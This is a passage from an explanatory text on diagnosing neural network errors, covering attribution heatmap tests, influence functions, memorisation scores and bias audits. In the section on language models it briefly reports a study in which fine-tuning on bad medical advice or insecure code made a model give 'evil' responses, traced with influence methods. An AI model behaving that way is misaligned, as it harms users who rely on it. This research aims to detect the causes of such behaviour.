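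*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to a newer kind of network, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches) called HiT. HiT's heatmaps changed greatly when its weights were randomized, so they passed the test. Passing is a minimum requirement, and a heatmap can pass without helping anyone find a fault.

### Looking for planted faults

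Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted faults in networks and checked whether 15 attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and versions of relevance propagation, revealed them. For one fault, they trained a network on birds pasted onto skies and dogs pasted onto bamboo forests. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it classified backgrounds with no animal in them with 97% accuracy. Most of the heatmaps showed the background. The researchers compared each heatmap with two ideal ones, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The first ideal was the same method's attribution for the background alone, and scores against it ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. The second was a plain mask of the background, against which 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and the other two scored below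 0.1.

Heatmaps did much worse at revealing wrong training labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels and compared the heatmaps for a mislabelled image with those from a network that had learned the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so someone looking at the heatmaps would probably not notice the fault.

In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw images, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier. Classifiers without defects received median ratings of 3 or 4, depending on the type of heatmap. Classifiers trained on wrong labels received 1 or 2, but the testers mostly rejected them because the predicted breeds were wrong. Classifiers that relied on backgrounds received 2 or 3. Most testers noticed that the heatmap highlighted an unexpected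 part of the image, yet some still recommended the classifier. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely less on predictions when they know less about the subject than they do about dogs.

An analyst usually doesn't know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this harder case with hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They gave the training images of one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they added it to images the network had put in other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the tag's class. They classed a network as faulty if more than 85% of predictions switched and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

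The table shows how closely the heatmaps for tagged images matched a mask of the tag alone. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image.

| Heatmap method | Hand X-rays: faulty network | Hand X-rays: normal network | Dogs: faulty network | Dogs: normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
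| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag both in faulty networks and in networks that ignored it. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the tag better in the normal network than in the faulty one. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that it caused the wrong prediction. On images without the tag, the heatmaps had no tag to highlight. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

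Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, half of whom knew that the network might use a shortcut. Those who did not know gave faulty networks a median rating of 3 out of 5 when they saw any of three kinds of explanation, and 4 when they saw none. The explanations made them a little more doubtful, but not enough to reject the networks. Among those who did know, only the group using TCAV clearly rejected the networks, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as "striped", affects the predictions. The students in the husky study probably did better because the snow was in the picture and they could recognise it as irrelevant.

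*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that this conclusion is too pessimistic because some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and it proposes a way to measure this for every type of explanation. But if the evidence is a difference between the explanations for a faulty network and a sound one, it will be of limited use to an analyst who has only one network. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) suggests testing the explanation methods first and using whichever does best. In its tests on a network with a planted shortcut, a smoothed and squared version of Integrated Gradients did better than the original.

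### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for model classes as flexible as neural networks, attribution methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at questions about how the model behaves, including whether it uses a spurious feature. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and linear if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sum of its attributions for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, so better heatmaps from these methods can't remove the problem.

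A model with a single input shows how completeness loses information. Suppose the baseline input is 0, the actual input is 1, and the output rises steadily from 0 to 1. The attribution must be 1. Now suppose the output instead rises to 2 when the input is 0.9, then falls to 1 when the input is 1. The attribution is still 1, because it depends only on the outputs at the baseline and actual inputs. But if these trends continue, a slight increase in the input would raise the output in the first case and lower it in the second. The attribution therefore doesn't show how a small change in the input would affect the output.

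The theorem shows only that these methods can fail. They work well on the husky, whose score is a simple weighted sum. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, which can work better than many complicated attribution methods. To find out whether snow made the classifier label the husky a wolf, we can remove the snow and run the classifier again. The 2022 tests with the hospital tag used the same approach to establish which networks were faulty. This approach requires a suspected feature to test, and a heatmap may be a reasonable way to find one.

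### Which part of the network failed?

Instead of asking which pixels caused an error, Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, asked which of the network's own parameters did. They worked with filters, groups of weights that each detect a visual pattern such as an edge or a texture. For a misclassified image with a known label, they calculated how strongly the loss responds to each weight and averaged the sizes of these responses over each filter k to get sₖ. Some filters matter for almost every image, so they then compared the result with the filter's mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ over a whole validation set:

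ŝₖ = (sₖ − μₖ) / σₖ

A filter with a response of 0.5, an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 3. A filter with a response of 2.0, an average of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores only 0.2, although its raw response is larger. Explaining a single error this way therefore requires a dataset from which to compute the averages and standard deviations.

Levin and colleagues tested whether high-scoring filters contribute to errors by switching them off in ResNet-50, a standard image network. Switching off the top 100 for each misclassified image lowered the network's confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters. Switching off around 30 corrected 12% of the errors. Switching off more corrected fewer, presumably because recognising the right class also depends on these filters.

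Images with similar filter scores tended to fail in similar ways. One group contained beagles that the network mistook for basset hounds and basset hounds that it mistook for beagles. The photographs were either taken from above or left out the legs, whose length is a major difference between the breeds. The researchers then took a single training step on one misclassified image, changing only the filters that scored highest for that image. Changing 150 filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected the image as often as changing the whole network. It also corrected some of the image's ten nearest neighbours by filter score, which came from a separate dataset and were not used in the training step. Changing randomly chosen filters corrected fewer of these neighbours.

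This is good evidence that the neighbouring errors share a cause, which a single heatmap can't show. But all the neighbours were already misclassified, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same step made any correct predictions wrong.

Suspect filters can also be traced back to the pixels that most affect them. ResNet-50 gave a photograph of a great white shark a 78% probability of being a killer whale and 4% of being a shark. The pixels that most affected the suspect filters were on a seal and a boat. Covering the seal lowered "killer whale" to 53%, which was still the top prediction. Covering the boat as well lowered it to 24% and raised "great white shark" to 44%. Levin and colleagues then pasted the seal and boat into 40 other shark photographs, and the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average. The effect is consistent but far too small to explain many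 errors by itself.

### The smallest set of features that settles the answer

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) proved in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that, for one kind of explanation, explaining one prediction is harder than explaining a whole network. A set of features is sufficient for an input if fixing those features guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A set is globally sufficient if this holds for every possible input. Their main results are for features that are either present or absent.

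If snow in the husky example can only be present or absent, it is sufficient by itself to determine the prediction. The score is at least 1 with snow and at most 0 without it. This is true of every photograph, so {snow} is also globally sufficient, and the snout can never change a prediction. LIME and SHAP still gave the snout a non-zero value because they explain the score, not the prediction.

Suppose a classifier with 20 features answers "wolf" if at least ten are present. For a photograph with all 20, any ten are sufficient for that answer, so there are 184,756 smallest sufficient sets. Only the full set of 20 is globally sufficient, meaning sufficient for every input, because any feature can decide the answer when exactly nine of the others are present. A sufficient set is minimal if no feature can be dropped from it. Bassan and colleagues proved that one input can have exponentially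 many minimal sufficient sets, but any network has only one minimal set that is globally sufficient.

An analyst can find the global set by starting with all the features and going through them one at a time, dropping each one if the remaining features are still sufficient. The order doesn't affect the result, so 20 features need 20 checks. For a single input, the same procedure finds a minimal set, but a different order might have led to a smaller one. The analyst may have to search a huge number of candidates to be sure of finding the smallest.

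Finding the smallest set in a neural network is coNP-complete globally and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for one input, which computer scientists widely believe is harder. Decision trees show the same pattern, but in linear models the task is easy for one input and coNP-complete globally.

The global problem is still hard, because every check must cover all possible inputs, and its answer may not be very useful. In a photo classifier, almost any pixel could change the class of some borderline image, so the global set probably contains nearly every pixel. The smallest set for one misclassified photo of a husky would explain much more about the mistake, but it is harder to compute.

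## Tracing one wrong prediction to the training data

An attribution may suggest that snow made a classifier label a husky as a wolf, but it doesn't show why the classifier treats snow as a sign of wolves. The classifier learned that pattern from its training examples. In the husky study, the researchers had planted the pattern, but an analyst usually has to search a large training set for the examples that led to an error.

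Leave-one-out retraining measures one example's effect exactly by removing the example, training the network again from the start, and comparing the two outputs. If the probability of "wolf" for the husky falls from 90% to 60% without a certain photograph, that photograph probably contributed to the error. But testing every example this way takes one training run per example, or about 1.2 million runs for ImageNet. The method can also miss the combined effect of similar examples. If the training set has 20 nearly identical photographs of a wolf in snow, removing any one of them may barely change the output.

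### Estimating the effect without retraining

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a tool from statistics that estimates these effects from a single trained network. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

At the minimum, the gradient ∇R (the list of slopes of R, one for each parameter) is zero. Now give one training example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ). The best parameters move by a small amount Δ, and the gradient at the new minimum is zero again:

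∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

For a small move, the first term is about HΔ. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that gives the curvature of the average loss, or how quickly its slopes change as the parameters move. The second term is about ε∇L(z, θ̂). Solving for Δ gives

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

To find the effect on a test input, multiply this by the gradient of the test loss and divide by ε:

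I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

This is the influence function. The last factor measures how strongly the training example pulls on each parameter. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a change in the parameters, which is small in directions where the other examples strongly constrain them. The first factor converts the parameter change into a change in the test loss. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains, a positive value means that giving the example more weight raises the test loss, so the example is harmful for that input, and a negative value means that it helps. Removing an example is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted change in the test loss is −I/n.

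The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries and is far too large to invert. Koh and Liang instead approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the test gradient. They do this once per test input, then multiply the result by the gradient of each training example.

### The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10

The formula is easy to check on a model that consists of a single number θ. Let the training values be 1, 2, 3 and 10, and let the loss for a value z be ½(z − θ)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ̂ = 4. For the value 10, the gradient is θ̂ − z = −6. The Hessian is 1. Removing the 10 means setting ε = −1/4, so

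Δ ≈ −(−1/4) × 1 × (−6) = −1.5

The influence function therefore predicts a new estimate of 2.5. The true answer is the mean of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2.

The difference arises because the estimate changes faster as the weight w of the 10 falls from 1 to 0. The estimate is (6 + 10w) / (3 + w). At w = 1 it changes by 1.5 per unit of weight, but by w = 0 the rate has risen to about 2.7 because the total weight is smaller. The influence function measures the rate at w = 1 and assumes that it stays the same.

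The formula can also overestimate the change in test loss. For a test value of 1, the loss is 4.5 and its gradient is 3, so I = −3 × 1 × (−6) = 18. The formula predicts that removing the 10 will lower the loss by 18/4 = 4.5, to zero, but the loss only falls to 0.5. The formula treats the test loss as a straight line too, and here the error from doing so outweighs the first error.

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects the first error by using only the curvature of the remaining examples. Summed rather than averaged over the examples, the curvature is 4 with the 10 and 3 without it. The predicted change is now −6/3 = −2, the correct value, instead of −6/4 = −1.5.

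They compared the two versions on five collections of images, text and audio, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples at a time. The standard estimate was usually too small, while the rescaled one was close to the result of retraining. The correction matters most when a model has about as many parameters as examples, or more, because a single example can then supply much of the curvature in some direction. All the models were logistic regressions, which are simple one-layer classifiers, so the results don't show how well the correction works for a whole deep network.

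### Four children in a hospital dataset

Koh and Liang tested whether they could use influence functions to find the cause of a realistic mistake. They trained a model on the records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. They then removed 20 of the 21 children who had not been readmitted, so three of the remaining four had been. The retrained model misclassified many children in the test set.

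The model's coefficients did not reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child. But when Koh and Liang calculated influences for one misclassified child, the four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The three who had been readmitted made the prediction worse, and the fourth made it better. This was an easy test for the method, because the model was a logistic regression and only a few examples caused the error.

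Influential examples don't have to look like the test input. In a network that separated dogs from fish, some of the training images that most helped it recognise a fish were dogs. A search for similar images would have missed them. For the husky, an analyst would check whether the harmful examples are wolves with similar faces or wolves photographed in similar snow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes using influence functions this way, to find out whether a prediction depends on a meaningful similarity or an accidental one, such as the background.

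An example's influence on its own loss, or self-influence, can help find wrong labels. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam. Checking the emails with the highest self-influence first uncovered the flipped labels sooner than checking those with the highest loss first or checking at random.

### When memorising helps

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure how far a network's correct answer on a training example depends on having trained on it. Their memorisation score for example i is

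mem(i) = P(right on i, trained with i) − P(right on i, trained without i)

The probabilities are taken over the random choices in training, such as the starting values of the parameters. If networks trained with a photograph classify it correctly 98% of the time and networks trained without it do so 10% of the time, the photograph's score is 0.88. An ordinary photograph scores close to zero because a network can classify it correctly after training only on the others.

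Calculating the scores one example at a time would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on random samples of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 70% of the training images in each sample. About 2,800 networks were trained with any given image and 1,200 without it, so the same networks could be used to score every image. Feldman and Zhang also used them to calculate each training image's influence on a particular test image, in the same way but using the chance of classifying the test image correctly.

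Memorisation was common. In ImageNet, for which 2,000 networks were trained, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of random images, even though many of the highest-scoring images were ambiguous or mislabelled.

Feldman and Zhang's explanation is that real data has a long tail of rare cases. Suppose a training set contains one photograph of a husky seen from behind. A network can't predict its label from the other huskies, but if it memorises the label, it may recognise a similar husky in the test set. Nothing in the training data distinguishes this photograph from a mislabelled wolf, so a training method that memorises the husky's label will also memorise the wolf's incorrect one.

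If this is right, many memorised images should each help with one or two test images. The researchers looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of getting a test image of the same class right by at least 15 percentage points. In CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those depended this strongly on only one training image. They then retrained without the training images in these pairs:

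| CIFAR-100 test images | All training images | Without those in the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.1% right | 73.5% right |
| The 888 in the pairs | 72.1% right | 45.4% right |

The 888 images account for 2.4 of the 2.5 points lost overall, so the removed images had helped the model almost only on images that look like them.

Some of this benefit is an artefact, because influences above 0.4 nearly always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session. Memorising those raises the test score without helping on new photographs. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were unrelated photographs of similar things. The experiment selected for helpful pairs, so we can't use it to estimate how often a memorised wrong label causes a mistake.

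Memorisation is therefore not always harmful overfitting. Feldman and Zhang warn that methods that limit it, including some that protect privacy, will probably reduce accuracy most for under-represented groups, whose examples are rare.

They also tried retraining only the last layer and keeping the rest of the network fixed, which made training 720 times faster. Only 38 CIFAR-100 images then scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Most of the memorising happens in the earlier layers, so an analysis of the last layer alone will miss it.

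### Checking the nearest neighbours

A much cheaper check needs no retraining and no Hessian. Bilgin and Gunestas (2022), in *Exploring Root Causes of CNN-Based Image Classifier Failures Using 3-Nearest Neighbors*, take a misclassified test image and find the three training images closest to it. They measure distance between the features that the network computes in its internal layers, because two photographs of huskies can have quite different pixels. They then run the network on the three neighbours and use its responses to classify the error as underfitting, overfitting or an outlier. (Underfitting means that the network has not learned the patterns even in its training data.)

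For a husky that the network labels a wolf, the reasoning might go like this:

| Three nearest training images | Network's predictions for them | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies | Wrong | Underfitting |
| Huskies | Right | Overfitting |
| Mostly other animals | Right | Outlier |

In the first case, the network misclassifies this kind of husky even in pictures it trained on. In the second, it has fitted the training pictures in a way that does not carry over to a similar new one. In the third, the training set seems to contain nothing like this husky, and collecting pictures of similar huskies would be a sensible fix. Bilgin and Gunestas tested their method on networks they had deliberately underfitted, overfitted or trained well, using MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

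This check can mislead because it finds the neighbours with the same network that made the error. If that network represents animals mainly by their backgrounds, the nearest images to a husky in snow will be wolves in snow, and the misclassified husky will look like an outlier even if the training set contains many huskies. An analyst can guard against this by using a different network to search for similar huskies. The method also finds only similar examples and does not show that they caused the error.

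### Why influence estimates fail in deep networks

The derivation of the influence function assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, but neither is normally true of a deep network. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with the results of removing examples and training further. The comparison used rank correlation, which is 1 if both methods rank the training examples in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

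For the MNIST test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters but only 0.22 in the much larger ResNet-50. On ImageNet, it was below 0.15 for both test images the researchers tried. The estimates also depended on training settings. In a tiny network that classified iris flowers, the correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.51 without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, though on CIFAR-10 leaving it out sometimes improved the estimates. Even within one small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image, and someone explaining a single error can't tell from the estimate alone whether it is reliable for that image.

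Part of the problem was the standard of comparison. When Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet network a little longer on all its images, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.68. A change that large could easily mask the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traces the mismatch between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining to five sources. Two are calculation errors, from the straight-line approximation and the approximate handling of the Hessian. The other three are differences in what is being calculated, and they caused most of the mismatch. Influence functions start from the trained network instead of a random one, keep the parameters close to their current values, and leave out the changes that come only from training for longer.

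The researchers therefore defined the proximal Bregman response function, which matches the formula better. It describes what happens when we raise the trained network's loss on one example while keeping its parameters and its other predictions close to what they were. The table shows the rank correlation of influence estimates on MNIST with this function and with two kinds of retraining.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained network | Proximal response |
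|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each figure comes from only 20 removed examples, but the pattern is clear. An analyst can therefore treat a high influence as decent evidence that the present network's error depends on a certain photograph of a wolf, but as poor evidence that a new network trained without that photograph would classify the husky correctly.

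### Effects on a distribution of networks

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) instead treat each training run as a draw from a distribution, because training the same network twice on the same data produces two different networks. An example's influence is the difference between the distribution of outputs when the training data includes it and when it doesn't.

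Suppose the probability of "wolf" for the husky varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and removing one photograph lowers the average by 1 point. We would learn almost nothing from comparing one run with the photograph to one run without it. We would need about 800 runs of each kind for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore think that low correlations with leave-one-out retraining may reflect noise in the retraining rather than a failure of the estimates.

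An average can also hide how much a training point affects the variation in predictions from run to run. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more. Feldman and Zhang's scores compare averages over thousands of networks, so they would not show this increase in variation directly.

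Mlodozeniec and colleagues also proved that influence functions can be derived without assuming that the loss has a single lowest point. They considered the exact sensitivity of the final parameters to an example's weight through every step of training. If training settles into a local minimum and some further conditions hold, this sensitivity approaches the influence function, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. In a test on predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two reached about 90% late in training. The experiments used small networks, and training of large ones often stops well before it settles. Averaging influence estimates over several trained networks takes less computation. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) says this can help with the difference between starting from a trained network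 and starting from a random one.

### Influence in language models

Influence functions for language models often pick out training texts that share words with the test prompt, even when the analyst cares about a broader behaviour such as flattery. To address this, *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the first factor in the formula, the gradient of the test loss, with the gradient of a concept's activation. The activation is how strongly the network's internal state points in a direction that researchers have linked to, for example, "evil" responses.

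They fine-tuned a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained faults such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated prompts too. They then removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained, and had another model rate how evil the responses were. The concept version worked best on all four datasets and took as long as ordinary influence functions, about 20 minutes for 1,000 examples. A cruder method only checks how strongly each training example activates the concept. It took 57 seconds and often did about as well as ordinary influence functions. Both the concept version and the cruder method need a concept chosen in advance, so they suit an analyst who already suspects what went wrong.

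It is harder to tell whether the top-ranked texts taught the model what it used. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence* by training pairs of models similar to GPT-2, an early language model, on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model in each pair on the full data and the other on data without certain texts, such as sentences with reflexive pronouns like "himself" or texts that link Warsaw with Poland. If only the first model learned the grammar or the fact, the removed texts were evidently the source, and a good method should rank them highly.

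On average the influential texts were relevant, but they did not always contain the property, and how often they did varied with the task, the model's size and the method. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work on larger models in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential only 30% to 55% of the time. An influence method that misses these documents isn't necessarily wrong, because a model can learn an answer from related facts. But in some of the studies the paper reviews, keyword search was better than influence methods at finding texts that state a given fact, so it may work better for an analyst looking for the document behind a false statement.

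Newer methods try to estimate influence with less computation and to match the results of retraining more closely. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) adjusts a model in two opposite directions and compares the training losses of the two versions, which avoids computing a gradient for every training example. It reports strong agreement with models retrained from scratch. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) points to several studies of language models in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting data. It therefore also tries rewriting the influential examples. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers should judge attribution by whether it improves their choice of training data, and adds that the examples that influenced a model most in the past may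 not be the best ones to train it on next.

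## Testing for bias with paired inputs and group error rates

Testers usually look for bias in two ways, since tracing one error to the training data can't establish it. In a global analysis, they compare the network's error rates across groups of people. In a local analysis, they change only a group marker in an input, such as a name, and see whether the output changes. Testers can find bias with one method and none with the other, even in the same network.

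### Counting errors by class and by group

A confusion matrix counts how often each true class received each prediction. Suppose a network screens 1,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have:

| | Predicted ill | Predicted healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 90 | 10 |
| Healthy | 45 | 855 |

The network classifies 945 of the 1,000 people correctly, an accuracy of 94.5%. It misses 10 of the 100 ill people, a false negative rate of 10%, and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 healthy people, a false positive rate of 5%. A network that classified everyone as healthy would still have an accuracy of 90%, but its false negative rate would be 100%. With more classes, the matrix has more rows and columns. For example, the "husky" row of an animal classifier's matrix would show how many huskies the network classified as wolves.

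Now suppose that 900 of the people belong to group A and 100 to group B, and that a tenth of each group is ill:

| | Accuracy | Ill people missed | Healthy people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 95.6% | 4 of 90 (4.4%) | 36 of 810 (4.4%) |
| Group B | 85.0% | 6 of 10 (60%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| Everyone | 94.5% | 10 of 100 (10%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |

The network misses most of the ill people in group B, but this barely affects overall accuracy because the group is small. If the network found all ten ill people in the group, overall accuracy would rise only to 95.1%.

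Real screening tools have similar gaps. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) reports that AI screening wrongly flagged 12% to 16% of healthy people who spoke only English and 28% to 37% of healthy people who also spoke other languages. These rates alone don't show whether accent, recording conditions or something else caused the difference.

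Language models sometimes give no answer, so a group's error rate depends on how the tester counts missing answers. In *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), models inferred voters' race from their names. One model, Haiku, labelled only 25.0% of Black voters, and 67.2% of those labels were correct. If a missing label counts as an error, Haiku's accuracy for Black voters falls to 16.8%.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial services that classified faces as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing collections of faces contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so the researchers built a new one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker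 groups. The table shows the error rates in 2017.

| Service | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The overall error rate depends heavily on who is in the test set. IJB-A, a US government benchmark, contained 4.4% darker-skinned women and 59.4% lighter-skinned men. If IBM's error rate within each group had stayed the same, its overall error rate on IJB-A would have been about 5% instead of 12.1%.

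Testers should also compare error rates for combinations of traits, such as skin tone and gender, because a gap between two groups may come from only some of their members. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% for darker faces and 4.7% for lighter ones, but it did equally well on darker and lighter men, so the whole difference came from women.

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have caused part of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose parliament had consistent portraits of 91 lighter and 346 darker people. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. Photo quality was evidently not the main cause, but skin colour itself may not have been either. They note that it may correlate with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training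 data.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for this group. Public criticism may have pushed the three named companies to improve, but without 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, we can't tell whether those two had improved as well.

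Audits of current models still find gaps between groups. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested how well two models answered spoken questions in different accents. The model gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% correctly for speakers with a General American accent and 88.1% for those with a Mandarin accent. For gemini-3.1-flash-live, the figures were 94.6% and 89.8%. Both models therefore failed nearly twice as often for Mandarin-accented speakers, a difference that is easier to see in error rates than in accuracies.

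### Twelve harmless clips

A group's error rate is uncertain if few cases lie behind it. For an observed rate p among n cases, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

An error rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points when measured on 300 cases, as with the night photographs earlier, and about 21 points when measured on 20. Only cases that could have produced the error count toward these totals. Group B in the screening example has 100 people, but its false negative rate of 60% comes from the ten who were ill, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88% (this range comes from an exact method, since the formula above is unreliable for so few cases).

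Subasi and Chudziak (2026) encountered this problem in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* with a classifier that flags harmful TikTok videos. Its accuracy ranged only from 93.8% to 97.3% across clips in Vietnamese, in English and in no detectable language, but its false positive rates differed more. The classifier wrongly flagged 4 of 46 harmless English clips (8.7%) and 2 of 12 harmless clips with no detectable language (16.7%). With only 12 clips, the 95% interval for the second rate runs from about 5% to 45%, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

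They found firmer evidence at an earlier stage, where they could use all 790 clips. The system passes at most 64 word pieces of each clip's text to the network, and this limit cut off more of the Vietnamese clips than of the English ones. The network therefore receives less of what Vietnamese speakers say, although this doesn't prove that it makes more mistakes about them.

Comparing many groups also makes false findings more likely. If 20 groups all have the same true error rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one of their 95% intervals will miss it. Subasi and Chudziak therefore used a correction that requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. Combining traits creates more groups with fewer people in each. Four racial groups, two genders and five age bands make 40 groups, so a test set of 1,000 people has an average of only 25 in each.

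### Better in every condition, worse overall

Groups can also differ in the kinds of input they supply. Suppose a speech recogniser makes these errors:

| Recordings | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 45 of 900 (5%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
| Noisy | 30 of 100 (30%) | 225 of 900 (25%) |
| All | 75 of 1,000 (7.5%) | 229 of 1,000 (22.9%) |

The recogniser does slightly better for group B in both conditions but makes three times as many errors for group B overall, because most of that group's recordings are noisy. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

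Both comparisons are correct. The overall rates describe what people in each group experience, while the rates within each noise level suggest that the recogniser handles group B's voices at least as well as group A's. If the noise comes from cheap phones, better handling of noise would probably help group B more than extra training on its voices. But splitting the data can hide unfair treatment. If the company that runs the recogniser had given group B worse microphones, comparing the groups within each noise level would hide the resulting disadvantage.

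### Changing only the name

A paired test runs the network on the same input twice, changing only the group marker, to avoid differences in the mix of inputs between groups. Economists have long tested employers this way, by sending matching job applications under different names.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models. They created pairs of fictitious candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender, and gave one a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. The model saw one candidate at a time, with the details of a real job posting, and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

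Only pairs with different answers affect the gap between the two "yes" rates. The gap is (b − c) / N, where N is the number of pairs, b is the number in which only the White-named candidate got a "yes", and c is the number in which only the Black-named candidate did. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, the gap was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names.

If names make no difference on average, b and c should be about equal. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from this:

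χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and GPT-3.5-turbo's is about 186. The formula treats the pairs as independent, but each job posting had four pairs. Gao and colleagues therefore also calculated the uncertainty with each posting as a single unit, and reached the same conclusions.

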